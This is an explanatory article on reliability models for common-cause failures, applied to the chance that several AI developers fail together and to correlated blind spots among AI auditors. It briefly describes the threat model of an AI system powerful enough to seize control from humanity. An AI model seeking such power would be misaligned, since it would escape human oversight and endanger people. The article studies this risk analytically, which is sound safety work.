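# Common-cause failure models and the effective number of independent AI attempts

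## Many attempts and the assumption that they are independent

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more units from one shared cause, such as a flood that stops both backup pumps in a power station. Reliability engineers use special models for these failures because multiplying the units' individual failure rates can give the wrong answer. If each of two pumps fails once in a hundred demands, multiplying the rates gives one double failure in ten thousand demands, which is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to resemble each other. They often calculate an effective number, which is how many independent answers would give as much information as the related ones they have.

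Both sets of tools are relevant to AI development. Several companies are trying to build AI systems much more capable than today's, and some failures of such systems might be irreversible. The chance that at least one company fails, or that all of them do, depends on how correlated their failures are.

### Why people count attempts

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend, often speak of a "first critical try". A try is critical if it relies on an assumption that, if false, would lead to an irreversible disaster. The usual example is an AI system powerful enough to succeed if it tried to take control from humanity. People are safe from less powerful systems partly because those systems are too weak to do much harm, but once a system is this powerful, their safety depends on what it chooses to do. Developers can learn from the failures of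 weaker systems, and they might catch and learn from an unsuccessful takeover attempt, but they cannot learn from the critical failure itself.

This logic alone is less alarming than it sounds, because every irreversible risk has the same form. A critical try with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure should not worry anyone. The worry comes from the belief that failure is reasonably likely, and people disagree sharply about that, mostly because they disagree about how much the lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones.

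Getting the first critical try right is also not enough, because the same developer may go on to build something more powerful, and its rivals may be making tries of their own. Some people who want fewer AI projects compare each project to a draw from an urn that holds a few bad balls, so that more draws make a bad one more likely. Others answer that one careful developer might find a safety method that everyone else then adopts. The draws would then be dependent, since the result of one would change the odds for the others.

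The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies' safety practices, gives a rough idea of how many draws to expect. It covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, chose them by looking at a public leaderboard of AI models as it stood in April 2026 and at which companies were still investing in the most advanced systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek although the company had no model near the top of the leaderboard at the time. The count of nine therefore depends on one organisation's selection rule, and ten is a convenient round number close to it.

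### Attempts, p and n

In these calculations, an attempt is one developer building or deploying an AI system whose failure would be catastrophic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the dangers of a race to build artificial general intelligence, sets the threshold for catastrophe at the death of at least 100 million people or something of comparable moral weight. The calculations count each attempt as either failing or not failing, and they work for any threshold that is the same for every developer.

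The probability that a single attempt fails, from any cause, is p, and the number of attempts that developers actually make is n. The value of n may be smaller than the number of companies in the field, because a company might give up, or a government or a successful rival might stop it, before it makes an attempt.

Two joint probabilities then matter. The any-failure probability is the probability that at least one of the n attempts fails, and the all-failure probability is the probability that all of them fail. The any-failure probability matters if a single AI system could take over without help from any other, because one failure is then enough for the worst outcome. The all-failure probability matters if no single system could do so, and people would lose control only if many systems sought power within the same short period, even without coordinating. Timing also matters in that situation,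 since failures six months apart would leave people time to deal with one before the next. Which situation will hold depends on technology and defence and can't be determined from the formulas here, so the calculations for each model below give both probabilities.

### The formulas under independence

Two attempts are independent if learning how one of them turned out would not change the probability that the other fails. For independent attempts, the probability of a combination of outcomes is the product of the separate probabilities. One attempt avoids failure with probability 1 − p, two attempts both avoid it with probability (1 − p)², and all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. Either every attempt avoids failure or at least one fails, so

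any-failure probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

All n attempts fail with a probability that comes from multiplying p by itself:

all-failure probability = p^n.

Every model that follows uses the same example of ten developers, each with a probability p = 0.1 of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.9^10, or 34.9%, so the chance that at least one fails is 65.1%. The chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

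If all ten developers instead rely on the same safety method, which has a 10% chance of being unsound, and nothing else can go wrong, then either all of them fail or none do. This is complete dependence, which in the urn picture means drawing one ball and giving each developer a copy. The chance that at least one developer fails and the chance that all ten fail are then both 10%.

Compared with independence, complete dependence lowers the any-failure probability by a factor of six and a half and raises the all-failure probability by a factor of a billion. The expected number of failures is n times p, which is one in both cases, but the failures are spread differently. With independent attempts there is a 38.7% chance of exactly one failure, a 19.4% chance of exactly two and a 7.0% chance of three or more. Under complete dependence, either no attempts fail or all ten do.

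The same issue arises when people estimate the risk from a single AI system over time. Suppose someone gives a system a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month. If every month carried an independent 5% risk, the chance of a catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. But the 5% may instead express doubt about whether the system's aims are safe, which is already settled when the developer switches it on. In that case, the chance after five years is still 5%, and running more copies of the same system does not raise it.

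### How much rests on p = 0.1

The value 0.1 is illustrative, because there is no record of past attempts from which to estimate p and expert opinion varies too widely to settle it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 14.4% for the risk of human extinction within 100 years, with individual estimates ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10 to 20%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.9%.

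These estimates are also of the total risk, and deriving the risk from one attempt requires an assumption about dependence. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole 14.4% were the probability of at least one failure in ten attempts. Then p would be about 1.5% if the attempts were independent and 14.4% if they were completely dependent. So two people could agree on the total risk and still differ almost tenfold about how risky each developer is.

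The table gives the results for ten developers at three values of p.

| Failure probability of each developer (p) | At least one fails, independent | All ten fail, independent | Either probability, complete dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 65.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | about 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

The probabilities under independence and complete dependence differ widely in every row, but the pattern changes with p. At p = 0.5, ten independent attempts are almost certain to include at least one failure, and ten failures out of ten are no longer extremely unlikely.

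Giving every developer the same p is another simplification. The Future of Life Institute gave the nine companies overall grades from C+ down to F, and although a grade for safety practices is not a probability of catastrophe, it would be surprising if the risks were all equal. When independent attempts have different probabilities, the any-failure probability is one minus the product of the separate values of 1 − p. If five of the ten developers had p = 0.05 and the other five had p = 0.15, the average would still be 0.1, and the any-failure probability would be 65.7% instead of 65.1%. The all-failure probability would drop to about a quarter of its former value, which was already negligible. A moderate spread in p therefore affects the any-failure probability far less than dependence does.

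### Failures that repel each other

Dependence between failures can also raise the any-failure probability above 65.1%, if the failures are negatively related. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, which together make a catastrophe more likely than any one of them would. It adds that some of these risks may be anti-correlated, because learning that misaligned AI could not realistically take over might make catastrophic misuse by people more probable.

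A near-disaster at one company might similarly frighten other developers into taking more care, so that one failure makes another less likely. In the extreme case, exactly one of the ten developers will fail, and each is equally likely to be the one. Every developer still has p = 0.1, but the any-failure probability is 100% and the all-failure probability is zero. This is a limiting case and not a forecast, since the influences people usually worry about, such as shared methods and suppliers, make failures more likely to occur together. But it means that a 10% failure probability for each developer is, by itself, compatible with an any-failure probability anywhere from 10% to 100%.

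### Pairwise correlation

Statisticians describe the cases between these extremes using the correlation between two events. Each attempt has a failure indicator, which is 1 if the attempt fails and 0 otherwise. The pairwise correlation, written rho, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the indicators of two attempts.

For yes/no events it takes a simple form. The average of an indicator is p, and its variance, the usual measure of spread, is p(1 − p). The product of the two indicators equals 1 only when both attempts fail, so the average of the product is the probability that both fail. The covariance is that probability minus p², which is what it would be under independence. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

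rho = (probability that both fail − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Suppose that developers A and B each fail with probability p = 0.1 and that the chance of both failing is 2.8%. The other entries of the two-by-two table follow from the totals.

| | B fails | B does not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.100 |
| A does not fail | 0.072 | 0.828 | 0.900 |
| Total | 0.100 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

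The top left entry, 0.028, is the all-failure probability for these two developers. Under independence it would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The excess is 0.018 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so rho is 0.018 / 0.09 = 0.2. The any-failure probability is the sum of the three entries in which at least one developer fails, which is 17.2%, compared with 19% under independence.

Even with a correlation of only 0.2, learning that A failed raises the probability that B failed from 10% to 28%, because in the top row 0.028 is 28% of 0.1. In general, the revised probability is p + rho(1 − p).

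A rho of 1 means that the two developers always fail or survive together. Because failure is a yes/no event, a rho of 0 means that their failures are independent. When p = 0.1 for both developers, rho cannot go down to −1. The probability that both fail cannot be less than zero, and putting zero into the formula gives −0.01 / 0.09, or about −0.11. Although this value looks close to zero, it is the strongest negative correlation possible between them.

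Unequal failure probabilities also lower the maximum possible correlation. The formula divides by the square root of the product of the two variances. If A fails with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.2, the correlation would be only about 0.46 even if B failed every time A did.

For two attempts with the same p, p and the correlation rho determine every entry in the table. Ten attempts have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, and p and the pairwise correlations do not determine most of their probabilities. Calculating those requires a model of how attempts fail together. The simplest one that reliability engineers use, the beta-factor model, splits each unit's failure probability into a part from independent causes and a part from shared causes that make the whole group fail at once.

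## The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming published the beta-factor model in 1975, in a report for the reactor company General Atomic on redundant safety systems. A redundant system has more units than it needs, so it keeps working when one breaks. Nuclear plants depend on redundancy for their most important safety equipment, and analysts who simply multiplied the units' failure probabilities made this equipment look far too safe. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen call the model perhaps the most common approach to the problem across industries.

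Suppose a pressure sensor fails to respond once in a thousand demands. If failures were independent, two sensors would both fail once in a million demands, and three would all fail once in a billion. But a technician might miscalibrate all of them, or dirt might plug the pipe they all read from. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from shared causes like these, the chance of losing both sensors is about 51 in a million. Adding a third sensor lowers the chance of losing them all only to about 50 in a million, which is fifty thousand times the figure for independent failures.

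### The formulas

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause occurs with probability c and fails every unit in the group. If it does not occur, each unit fails independently with probability q. A unit can therefore fail in two ways, and its total failure probability is

p = c + (1 − c)q.

The beta factor is the share of this total that comes from the shared cause:

beta = c / p.

An analyst chooses p and beta, then calculates c and q. The shared cause has probability c = beta × p, and rearranging the first equation gives q = (p − c) / (1 − c). If p is 0.1 and beta is 0.5, then c is 0.05 and q is about 0.0526. q is slightly above 0.05 because it applies only when the shared cause has not already failed the unit.

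No unit fails if the shared cause stays away and all n units also escape their own separate causes. Hence

any-failure probability = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^n.

All the units fail if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not occur and every unit happens to fail separately:

all-failure probability = c + (1 − c)q^n.

When p is very small, two failures with separate causes almost never happen together, and the formulas become simpler. The chance of at least one failure is then roughly the chance of the shared cause plus n times the chance of a separate failure. Because the separate part of p is (1 − beta)p, this gives

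any-failure probability ≈ p[beta + (1 − beta)n]

all-failure probability ≈ beta × p.

Engineers can rely on these approximations because their units seldom fail. With ten units, p = 0.001 and beta = 0.1, the any-failure approximation gives 0.910%, and the exact answer is 0.906%. With the same beta, the any-failure approximation gives 91% for ten developers who each fail with probability 0.1, but the exact answer is 61.8%. The all-failure approximation is much more accurate, since with ten developers q^n is negligible even when p is 0.1.

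### Ten developers

The table applies the exact formulas to the ten developers with p = 0.1.

| Beta | Probability of the shared cause (c) | At least one developer fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0 | 65.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 64.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 54.1% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 44.7% | 5.0% |
| 1 (complete dependence) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

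Even a beta of 0.01 raises the all-failure probability by a factor of ten million, while the any-failure probability hardly changes. The any-failure probability falls to half its value under independence only when beta is well above 0.5. A rough estimate of a small beta is therefore good enough for calculating the chance of any failure, but not the chance that every developer fails, which is almost exactly proportional to beta.

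Adding developers also affects the all-failure and any-failure probabilities differently. With beta = 0.5, one developer fails with probability 10%, two both fail with probability 5.26%, and three all fail with probability 5.01%. Further developers barely reduce the all-failure probability, because the term (1 − c)q^n is already close to zero and the probability cannot fall below c, which is 5% here. The any-failure probability keeps rising, to 44.7% with ten developers, 67.8% with twenty and 93.6% with fifty.

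The engineers who first used the model had little reason to care about that second trend. If a plant needs only one working pump, a fourth pump that fails costs some money but does no other harm, so the engineers only need to worry about all four failing together. But if one failed AI system is enough for a catastrophe, each extra developer adds risk. If the developers share a serious weakness, each extra one also adds little protection against all of them failing.

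### Converting between beta and rho

Beta and the pairwise correlation rho both express dependence, and within this model either one determines the other once p is known. Two given developers both fail with probability c + (1 − c)q². Subtracting p² gives the covariance, which simplifies to c(1 − c)(1 − q)². The variance is p(1 − p), and since a developer avoids failure only by avoiding both kinds of cause, 1 − p equals (1 − c)(1 − q). Dividing the covariance by the variance leaves

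rho = c(1 − q) / p = beta(1 − q).

Writing q in terms of p and beta gives a formula that needs only those two:

rho = beta(1 − p) / (1 − beta × p).

At p = 0.1, a beta of 0.5 gives a rho of 0.45 / 0.95, or 0.474, and a beta of 0.1 gives a rho of 0.091. Rho is smaller than beta whenever beta is between 0 and 1, and the gap widens as failure becomes more common. At p = 0.5, a beta of 0.5 gives a rho of 0.333.

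The conversion also runs backwards:

beta = rho / (1 − p + rho × p).

The earlier pair of developers, A and B, had p = 0.1 and rho = 0.2, which corresponds to a beta of 0.217. If all ten developers fitted the model with that beta, the probability that at least one fails would be 57.5%, and the probability that all fail would be 2.2%. These figures assume that the shared cause makes every developer fail, and other models with the same rho give different answers. The model also cannot represent a negative rho, because c is a probability and cannot be negative.

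### How engineers choose beta

Engineers estimate beta from expert judgement, checklists or records of past failures. Records are best when there are enough of them, but joint failures are rare, and designers often need a value before the system exists.

R. A. Humphreys proposed a scoring method in 1987 that is still the basis of some checklists. An engineer grades the system from a (worst) to e (best) on eight sub-factors: separation, similarity, complexity, analysis, procedures, training, environmental control and tests. Each grade adds a set number of points, and beta is the total divided by 50,000. In the table as Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce it, the worst grade for procedures adds 3,000 points, the most for any sub-factor, and the best adds 10. A system graded c on everything scores 875 points, for a beta of 0.0175. Lowering only its procedures grade to a would raise beta to 0.074.

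The engineer adds the scores, so one serious weakness can dominate the result. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, applied a version of the method to software in nuclear control systems. They preferred adding the scores over multiplying them, because multiplication may make beta too low.

Humphreys set the worst possible score to give a beta of 0.30 and the best to give 0.001. Bao and colleagues explain that he chose these limits to match values in the literature of the time. Scoring ten AI developers this way would therefore give a beta of at most 0.30, even if all ten used identical methods. The method can rank designs of the kind Humphreys had in mind, but its upper limit is an assumption about industrial equipment.

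The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, has its own checklist. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, it contains 37 questions about protective measures: 20 on physical design (including separation and diversity), 10 on human operators, 4 on the environment and 3 on analysis. Each "yes" adds to a score, and a table converts the total into a beta between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit that makes the decision, or between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the action.

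Rausand and Lundteigen criticize this checklist for several reasons. Even designers find some of the questions ambiguous, and the standard does not explain the scores. Improving on one or two questions may leave beta unchanged, so a company has little reason to make small improvements. The checklist also gives a lot of credit for diversity, although some industries avoid diverse equipment because it complicates maintenance and makes human error more likely. These objections matter less to an engineer who wants a reasonable default than to someone who needs the true beta of a particular system.

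The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decades of failure reports. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its risk analysts, notes that plant operators have mostly replaced the beta-factor model with the multiple-Greek-letter model, which allows for causes that make only part of a group fail. The handbook still recommends considering the beta factor where information about shared failures is limited or missing, and AI developers have very little of this information.

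### Uses on AI systems in 2026

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applied the model to AI systems that audit other AI systems, out of concern that an auditor built from the same parts as the audited system might have the same blind spots. A fault escapes if the audited system and every auditor miss it, so the escape probability is an all-failure probability, where a failure means missing the fault.

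They built the shared cause from the components that the two systems have in common, such as the underlying model, the alignment training data, the tools and the hosting. Each shared component has its own probability of making both systems miss a fault. The shared cause is absent only if no component has this effect, so c is one minus the product of the probabilities that each component does not. For example, two shared components with probabilities of 2% and 3% would give c = 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.94%. The rest of the derivation is the same as above and gives the same formula for rho.

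This construction makes beta easier to discuss, because an analyst can ask what would happen if the systems stopped sharing a particular component. But it requires a probability for each component, which Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that nobody can currently estimate. They treat the components as acting independently, which overstates c if two of them cause misses through the same mechanism.

Their calculations use p = 0.1 and a beta for each of four degrees of separation between the auditor and the audited system. The table shows the results.

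| What the auditor has in common with the audited system | Assigned beta | Chance that one auditor catches a fault the system missed | Escape probability with unlimited auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | 0.70 | 29.0% | 7.0% |
| Different model family, vendor and tools | 0.46 | 50.9% | 4.6% |
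| Models from several vendors, plus a fixed rule-based checker | 0.05 | 85.9% | 0.5% |

The last row's figures apply to faults that the rule-based checker cannot settle alone. In every row, the escape probability comes close to its floor after three or four auditors. A single auditor whose misses were independent of the system's would leave 1% of faults undetected, fewer than any number of auditors in the first three rows would leave. One auditor from the last row would leave 1.41%. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that none of their four arrangements is fully independent on faults the checker cannot settle alone.

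Of the four betas, only 0.46 is linked to measurements of AI. A separate study found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes, which corresponds to a rho of about 0.44 and, at p = 0.1, a beta of about 0.46. The resulting floor of 4.6% is the highest compatible with that correlation, and a model of shared difficulty can fit the same correlation with no floor. The judges were grading text, not auditing systems, so the figure is at most weak evidence about auditors and even weaker evidence about AI developers.

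Ghanem and Al-Bander compare the beta factor of 0.46 with the range of 0.005 to 0.05 that they attribute to IEC 61508 for diverse programmable electronics. They conclude that using different AI vendors removes far less dependence than engineers expect from diverse hardware. They are probably right about the direction of the difference, but the figures come from different procedures. The 0.46 is converted from observed errors on hard judgements, while the IEC 61508 range comes from a checklist that cannot give a logic unit more than 0.05.

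*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on working AI systems. The test used three language models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each model read a chemical's page from the European Chemicals Agency and listed its official hazard statements, and a majority vote combined the models' lists. Each model processed nine substances ten times.

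The three models had very different failure rates. GPT-5-mini made no errors, and on substances with several hazard statements Gemini failed 7 of 69 runs and Qwen failed 30 of 70. The standard beta factor assumes the same failure probability p for every model, so Tunctürk and colleagues defined the shared cause as a fraction of the strongest model's failure probability. They then set each model's independent failure probability to make up the rest of that model's total.

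They tried fractions from 0 to 1. With a flawless voting step, they estimated that the whole system's failure probability was between 3.5% and 6.1% at a fraction of 0, and between 3.5% and 7.1% at a fraction of 1. The shared cause made so little difference because its probability was at most that of the strongest model failing, which was tiny. The system's estimated failures came mainly from the two weaker models failing together and outvoting the strongest.

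The fraction is an assumption here too. If the errors were independent, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. This is weak evidence because repeated runs on one substance tended to give the same result, leaving only a handful of separate cases. All of Gemini's failures came from a single substance. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest estimating the fraction from how often the models disagree on new inputs.

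The treatment of unequal units does carry over to developers. A cause that makes every developer fail must also make the safest one fail, so it cannot be more likely than that developer's total failure probability. If one of the ten had a failure probability of 1%, the probability that all ten fail could not exceed 1%, whatever causes the other nine shared.

### When the shared cause spares someone

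In practice, a shared cause often disables some components in a group and leaves the rest working, but the beta-factor model does not account for this. Rausand and Lundteigen show the effect with two alarm designs, one that needs one of its two channels to work and one that needs two of its three. The model adds the same amount to the failure probability of both designs for shared causes, although a cause that disabled two of the three channels would defeat the second design and a cause that disabled only one channel would defeat neither.

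Bao and colleagues studied a reactor shutdown system with 16 identical processors in four divisions, each with two racks of two processors. They considered causes that would disable all 16 processors, the four in one division, or the two in one rack. They kept the beta-factor approach but gave each of these groups its own beta, then added the betas to get the total share of a processor's failures that comes from shared causes.

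Shared failures also seem less common across reactor units than within one. The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause events at US nuclear plants from 1989 to 2021 and found that only about 10% involved similar components in different units. As an interim measure, its analysts now multiply their usual shared-failure parameters by 0.1 when the components are in different units. The NRC describes the review as preliminary. Its database records events one unit at a time, so analysts have to infer failures across units by comparing reports, and may have missed some. Even so, the result is a reason not to apply a beta measured inside one organisation, with one maintenance crew and one set of procedures, to ten separate companies.

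Timing raises a related problem. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish sudden shocks, which fail several units at once, from stresses such as heat or vibration, which wear them out over time. A flaw in a widely used safety method might act more like a stress. One developer might discover it months before the others reached the same point, and if the others then stopped, a flaw shared by all ten would not cause all ten to fail.

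The size of the error depends on which probability is being estimated. In the row for beta = 0.5, p is 0.1 and half of each developer's failure probability comes from shared causes that strike all ten developers. If the shared cause instead struck five developers at random, it would have to occur with probability 10% for each developer to face a 5% chance of being hit. The any-failure probability would then be 47.6%, compared with 44.7% in the beta-factor model. The all-failure probability would fall from 5% to about one in 25 million, because the other five developers would have to fail separately at the same time.

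The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail. For a given share of failures from shared causes, this gives close to the highest possible probability that all components fail, and close to the lowest possible probability that at least one does. The assumption is therefore cautious for an engineer with redundant pumps, who worries only about losing them all, but it understates the risk for someone worried that a single AI system could cause a catastrophe.

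## Causes that fail only some of the group: the multiple-Greek-letter and alpha-factor models

Reliability engineers describe causes that fail only part of a group with a set of probabilities called the basic parameters, one for each number of units a cause can fail. Q_k is the probability that a cause fails k particular units and no others. With four developers, A, B, C and D, Q_1 is the probability that a cause fails A alone, Q_2 is the probability that a single cause fails A and B but neither C nor D, and Q_4 is the probability that a single cause fails all four.

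The model treats the units as interchangeable, so the same Q_2 applies to A and B, to C and D, and to every other pair. Without that assumption, it would need a parameter for every combination of units that can fail together. There are 2^m − 1 combinations for m units, which is 15 for four developers and 1,023 for ten. Interchangeable units need only m parameters, one for each number of units that can fail together. The assumption suits identical pumps better than companies, since two of the ten developers might share a supplier that the others avoid. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, note that analysts can relax it, but that the formulas then become much more complicated.

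Developer A belongs to three of the possible pairs and three of the possible trios, so its total failure probability is

p = Q_1 + 3Q_2 + 3Q_3 + Q_4.

For m units, the coefficient of Q_k is C(m − 1, k − 1), the number of ways to choose k − 1 items from m − 1.

Analysts can seldom measure the basic parameters directly, because most failure records cover one unit at a time and events involving more than two units are rare. The nuclear industry's two most widely used models therefore start from p, for which there is usually plenty of data, and add a few fractions that describe how failures spread.

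### The Greek letters

The multiple-Greek-letter model extends the beta factor with further conditional probabilities. Suppose developer A has failed. Beta is the probability that the same cause made at least one other developer fail. If it did, gamma is the probability that it made at least two others fail. If it made at least two others fail, delta is the probability that it made at least three others fail. A group of m developers needs m − 1 letters.

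For four developers, the basic parameters are

Q_1 = (1 − beta) × p

Q_2 = beta × (1 − gamma) × p / 3

Q_3 = beta × gamma × (1 − delta) × p / 3

Q_4 = beta × gamma × delta × p.

The divisions by three share the probability among the three pairs, or three trios, that include A. The NRC's guidelines on common-cause failure, the report NUREG/CR-5485, give the formula for a group of any size. If the conditional probabilities are g_2 (beta), g_3 (gamma), g_4 (delta) and so on, with g_1 = 1 and g_(m+1) = 0, then

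Q_k = g_1 × g_2 × … × g_k × (1 − g_(k+1)) × p / C(m − 1, k − 1).

If gamma and delta are both 1, the multiple-Greek-letter model reduces to the beta-factor model. Every cause that reaches a second developer then reaches all of them, so Q_2 and Q_3 are zero and Q_4 is beta × p.

Now let p = 0.1 and let beta, gamma and delta all be 0.5. Q_1 is 0.05, Q_2 is 0.0083, Q_3 is 0.0042 and Q_4 is 0.0125. The probability that all four fail is about 1.4%. Most of this is the 1.25% chance of a cause that makes all four fail. The next largest contribution, 0.08%, comes from a cause that makes three developers fail while the fourth fails from a separate cause.

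The table compares this with independence and with the beta-factor model. The last two columns extend the example to ten developers, with all nine letters set to 0.5.

| Model | At least one of four fails | All four fail | At least one of ten fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34.4% | 0.01% | 65.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Beta factor, beta = 0.5 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 44.7% | 5.0% |
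| Greek letters, all 0.5 | 24.8% | 1.4% | 50.7% | 0.02% |

In both of the last two rows, shared causes account for half of each developer's failure probability. With ten developers, the probability that at least one fails differs by only six percentage points between the rows, but the probability that all ten fail differs by a factor of about 200. In the row where that probability is lower, a cause that fails one developer must spread to the other nine in succession, with an even chance of stopping at each step.

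The probability that all ten fail therefore depends heavily on the later letters. If beta stays at 0.5 and the other eight letters are 0.9, the chance of a cause that affects all ten is 0.05 × 0.9^8, or 2.2%. An engineer with records of four-pump systems may have some basis for choosing delta. For ten AI developers, the ninth letter is the probability that a catastrophic cause that has affected nine companies also affects the tenth, and no one has data on that.

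### The rare-event approximation

Adding the basic parameters to get p relies on the rare-event approximation, as do the simplified beta-factor formulas. This approximation treats the possible causes as if no two could occur together, so it counts any overlap twice.

At p = 0.1, the overlap has a small effect. If the 15 causes in the four-developer example occur independently, each developer fails with probability 9.65%, slightly below the intended 10%. The error is larger for the probability that at least one developer fails. Adding the probabilities of all 15 causes gives 27.9%, while the exact figure is 24.8%.

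For ten developers, the sum is 69.3% and the exact figure is 50.7%. The sum is even higher than the 65.1% for independent developers, which is impossible when shared causes make failures more likely to coincide. The multiple-Greek-letter figures in the table come from the exact calculation.

When two pumps that seldom fail are both found broken in one test, coincidence is a poor explanation, and engineers can count the event as a shared failure. This reasoning does not work when each developer has a failure probability of p = 0.1. Ten independent developers then have a 26.4% chance of two or more failures, and about 40% of outcomes with any failure would involve more than one developer, although no cause was shared. Because the number of failures alone could suggest a strong dependence that did not exist, an analyst would also need to know why each developer failed.

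### Counting events instead of units

The alpha-factor model describes the same basic parameters through the events that occur in a group. The alpha factor alpha_k is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly k units. Since there are C(m, k) different sets of k units, the fraction is

alpha_k = C(m, k) × Q_k / [C(m, 1) × Q_1 + C(m, 2) × Q_2 + … + C(m, m) × Q_m].

In the four-developer example, 71.6% of failure events involve one developer, 17.9% involve two, 6.0% involve three and 4.5% involve all four. To go the other way, an analyst first calculates the average number of units per event, alpha_t = alpha_1 + 2alpha_2 + … + m × alpha_m, and then

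Q_k = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (alpha_k / alpha_t) × p.

Here alpha_t is 1.433, and the formula returns a Q_4 of 0.0125, as it should.

The Greek letters follow from the alpha factors if each event counts once for every unit that fails in it:

beta = (2alpha_2 + 3alpha_3 + 4alpha_4) / alpha_t

gamma = (3alpha_3 + 4alpha_4) / (2alpha_2 + 3alpha_3 + 4alpha_4)

delta = 4alpha_4 / (3alpha_3 + 4alpha_4).

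All three equal 0.5 in the example. Events that involve all four developers are only 4.5% of events but, because of the weighting, account for 12.5% of each developer's failure probability.

The two models describe the same parameters, so the choice between them is about estimation. NUREG/CR-5485 recommends the alpha factors because analysts can estimate them by counting events. Suppose a plant's records show 100 single failures and two events in which all four units failed. The alpha-factor estimate is two events out of 102. To estimate the Greek letters, analysts count failed units, which gives a beta of eight shared failures out of 108. An analyst who then treats those eight failures as separate observations counts four times as much evidence of shared failure as there is, and will be too confident in the resulting beta.

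Another advantage of the alpha-factor model, according to Troffaes and colleagues, is that it separates a unit's total failure rate, which analysts often know well, from the fractions that describe joint failures, about which they know little. AI developers know neither well, so this advantage mostly disappears for them.

### What staggered testing changes

Most records of nuclear equipment failures come from tests, and a plant's test schedule affects how often it discovers shared failures. Some plants test all the units in a group at once. For emergency diesel generators, plants usually use a staggered test scheme, in which they test one generator at a time so that the others can still supply power. If one fails, the plant's operating rules require checks on the others within 24 hours.

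If a cause has disabled generators A and B in a group of three, a plant that tests all three together has one chance per cycle to find the problem. A plant that tests them separately has two chances, when it tests A and when it tests B, and would have three if the cause had disabled all three generators. Relative to single failures, an event that involves k units therefore appears k times as often under staggered testing as under simultaneous testing.

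An analyst who uses staggered records has to correct for this, and the formula becomes

Q_k = alpha_k × p / C(m − 1, k − 1).

For a pair of units, this formula gives about half the probability of a double failure that the earlier one does for the same alpha factor. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, analyzed records of American diesel generators that failed to start. The data contained the equivalent of 145.4 single failures and one complete double failure. Causes that disable both generators in a pair account for 1.36% of each generator's failure probability if the tests were simultaneous, and 0.68% if they were staggered.

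Degonish notes that industry databases do not usually record the test scheme, so analysts must assume one. His printed final probabilities for the simultaneous scheme are too low because they leave out the factor k. For generators that fail to start, his single and double parts add up to less than the total he began with. With the factor restored, the chance that a shared cause keeps both generators from starting is about 38 in a million under simultaneous testing and 19 in a million under staggered testing.

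AI developers release their systems at different times, so a record of their failures would be closer to staggered testing. If a flaw in a widely used method affected three companies, it could be discovered at any of the three. If the others then checked their own systems, the record would contain more shared failures, relative to single ones, than if every company were tested on the same day.

### Estimating from a handful of events

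The simplest estimate of an alpha factor divides n_k, the number of events that involved exactly k units, by the total number of events. Determining n_k is difficult because real events are often ambiguous.

In a 2008 event in Degonish's data, one of five diesel generators failed because of inadequate maintenance, and the other four were slightly degraded. Analysts gave each degraded generator a 0.1 chance of having effectively failed. That makes the probability 65.6% (0.9^4) that only one generator failed, 29.2% that two did, 4.9% that three did and less than 0.5% that more did. This list of probabilities is called an impact vector, and it lets an analyst spread one event over several failure counts.

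Analysts also have to adjust events for groups of different sizes. To apply the 2008 event to a plant with two generators, they imagine drawing two of the original five at random. Four of the ten possible pairs contain the failed generator and a degraded one, and both fail with probability 0.1. The other six pairs contain two degraded generators, and both fail with probability 0.01. The average is 0.046, so the event counts as 0.046 of a double failure.

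Degonish lists three shared events in which generators started but then stopped while running. Converted to pairs of generators, these events count as 1, 0.33 and 0.046 double failures, a total of 1.38, alongside about 179 single failures. The resulting alpha_2 for the building's most important equipment is 0.77%, based on one clear double failure and two partial ones.

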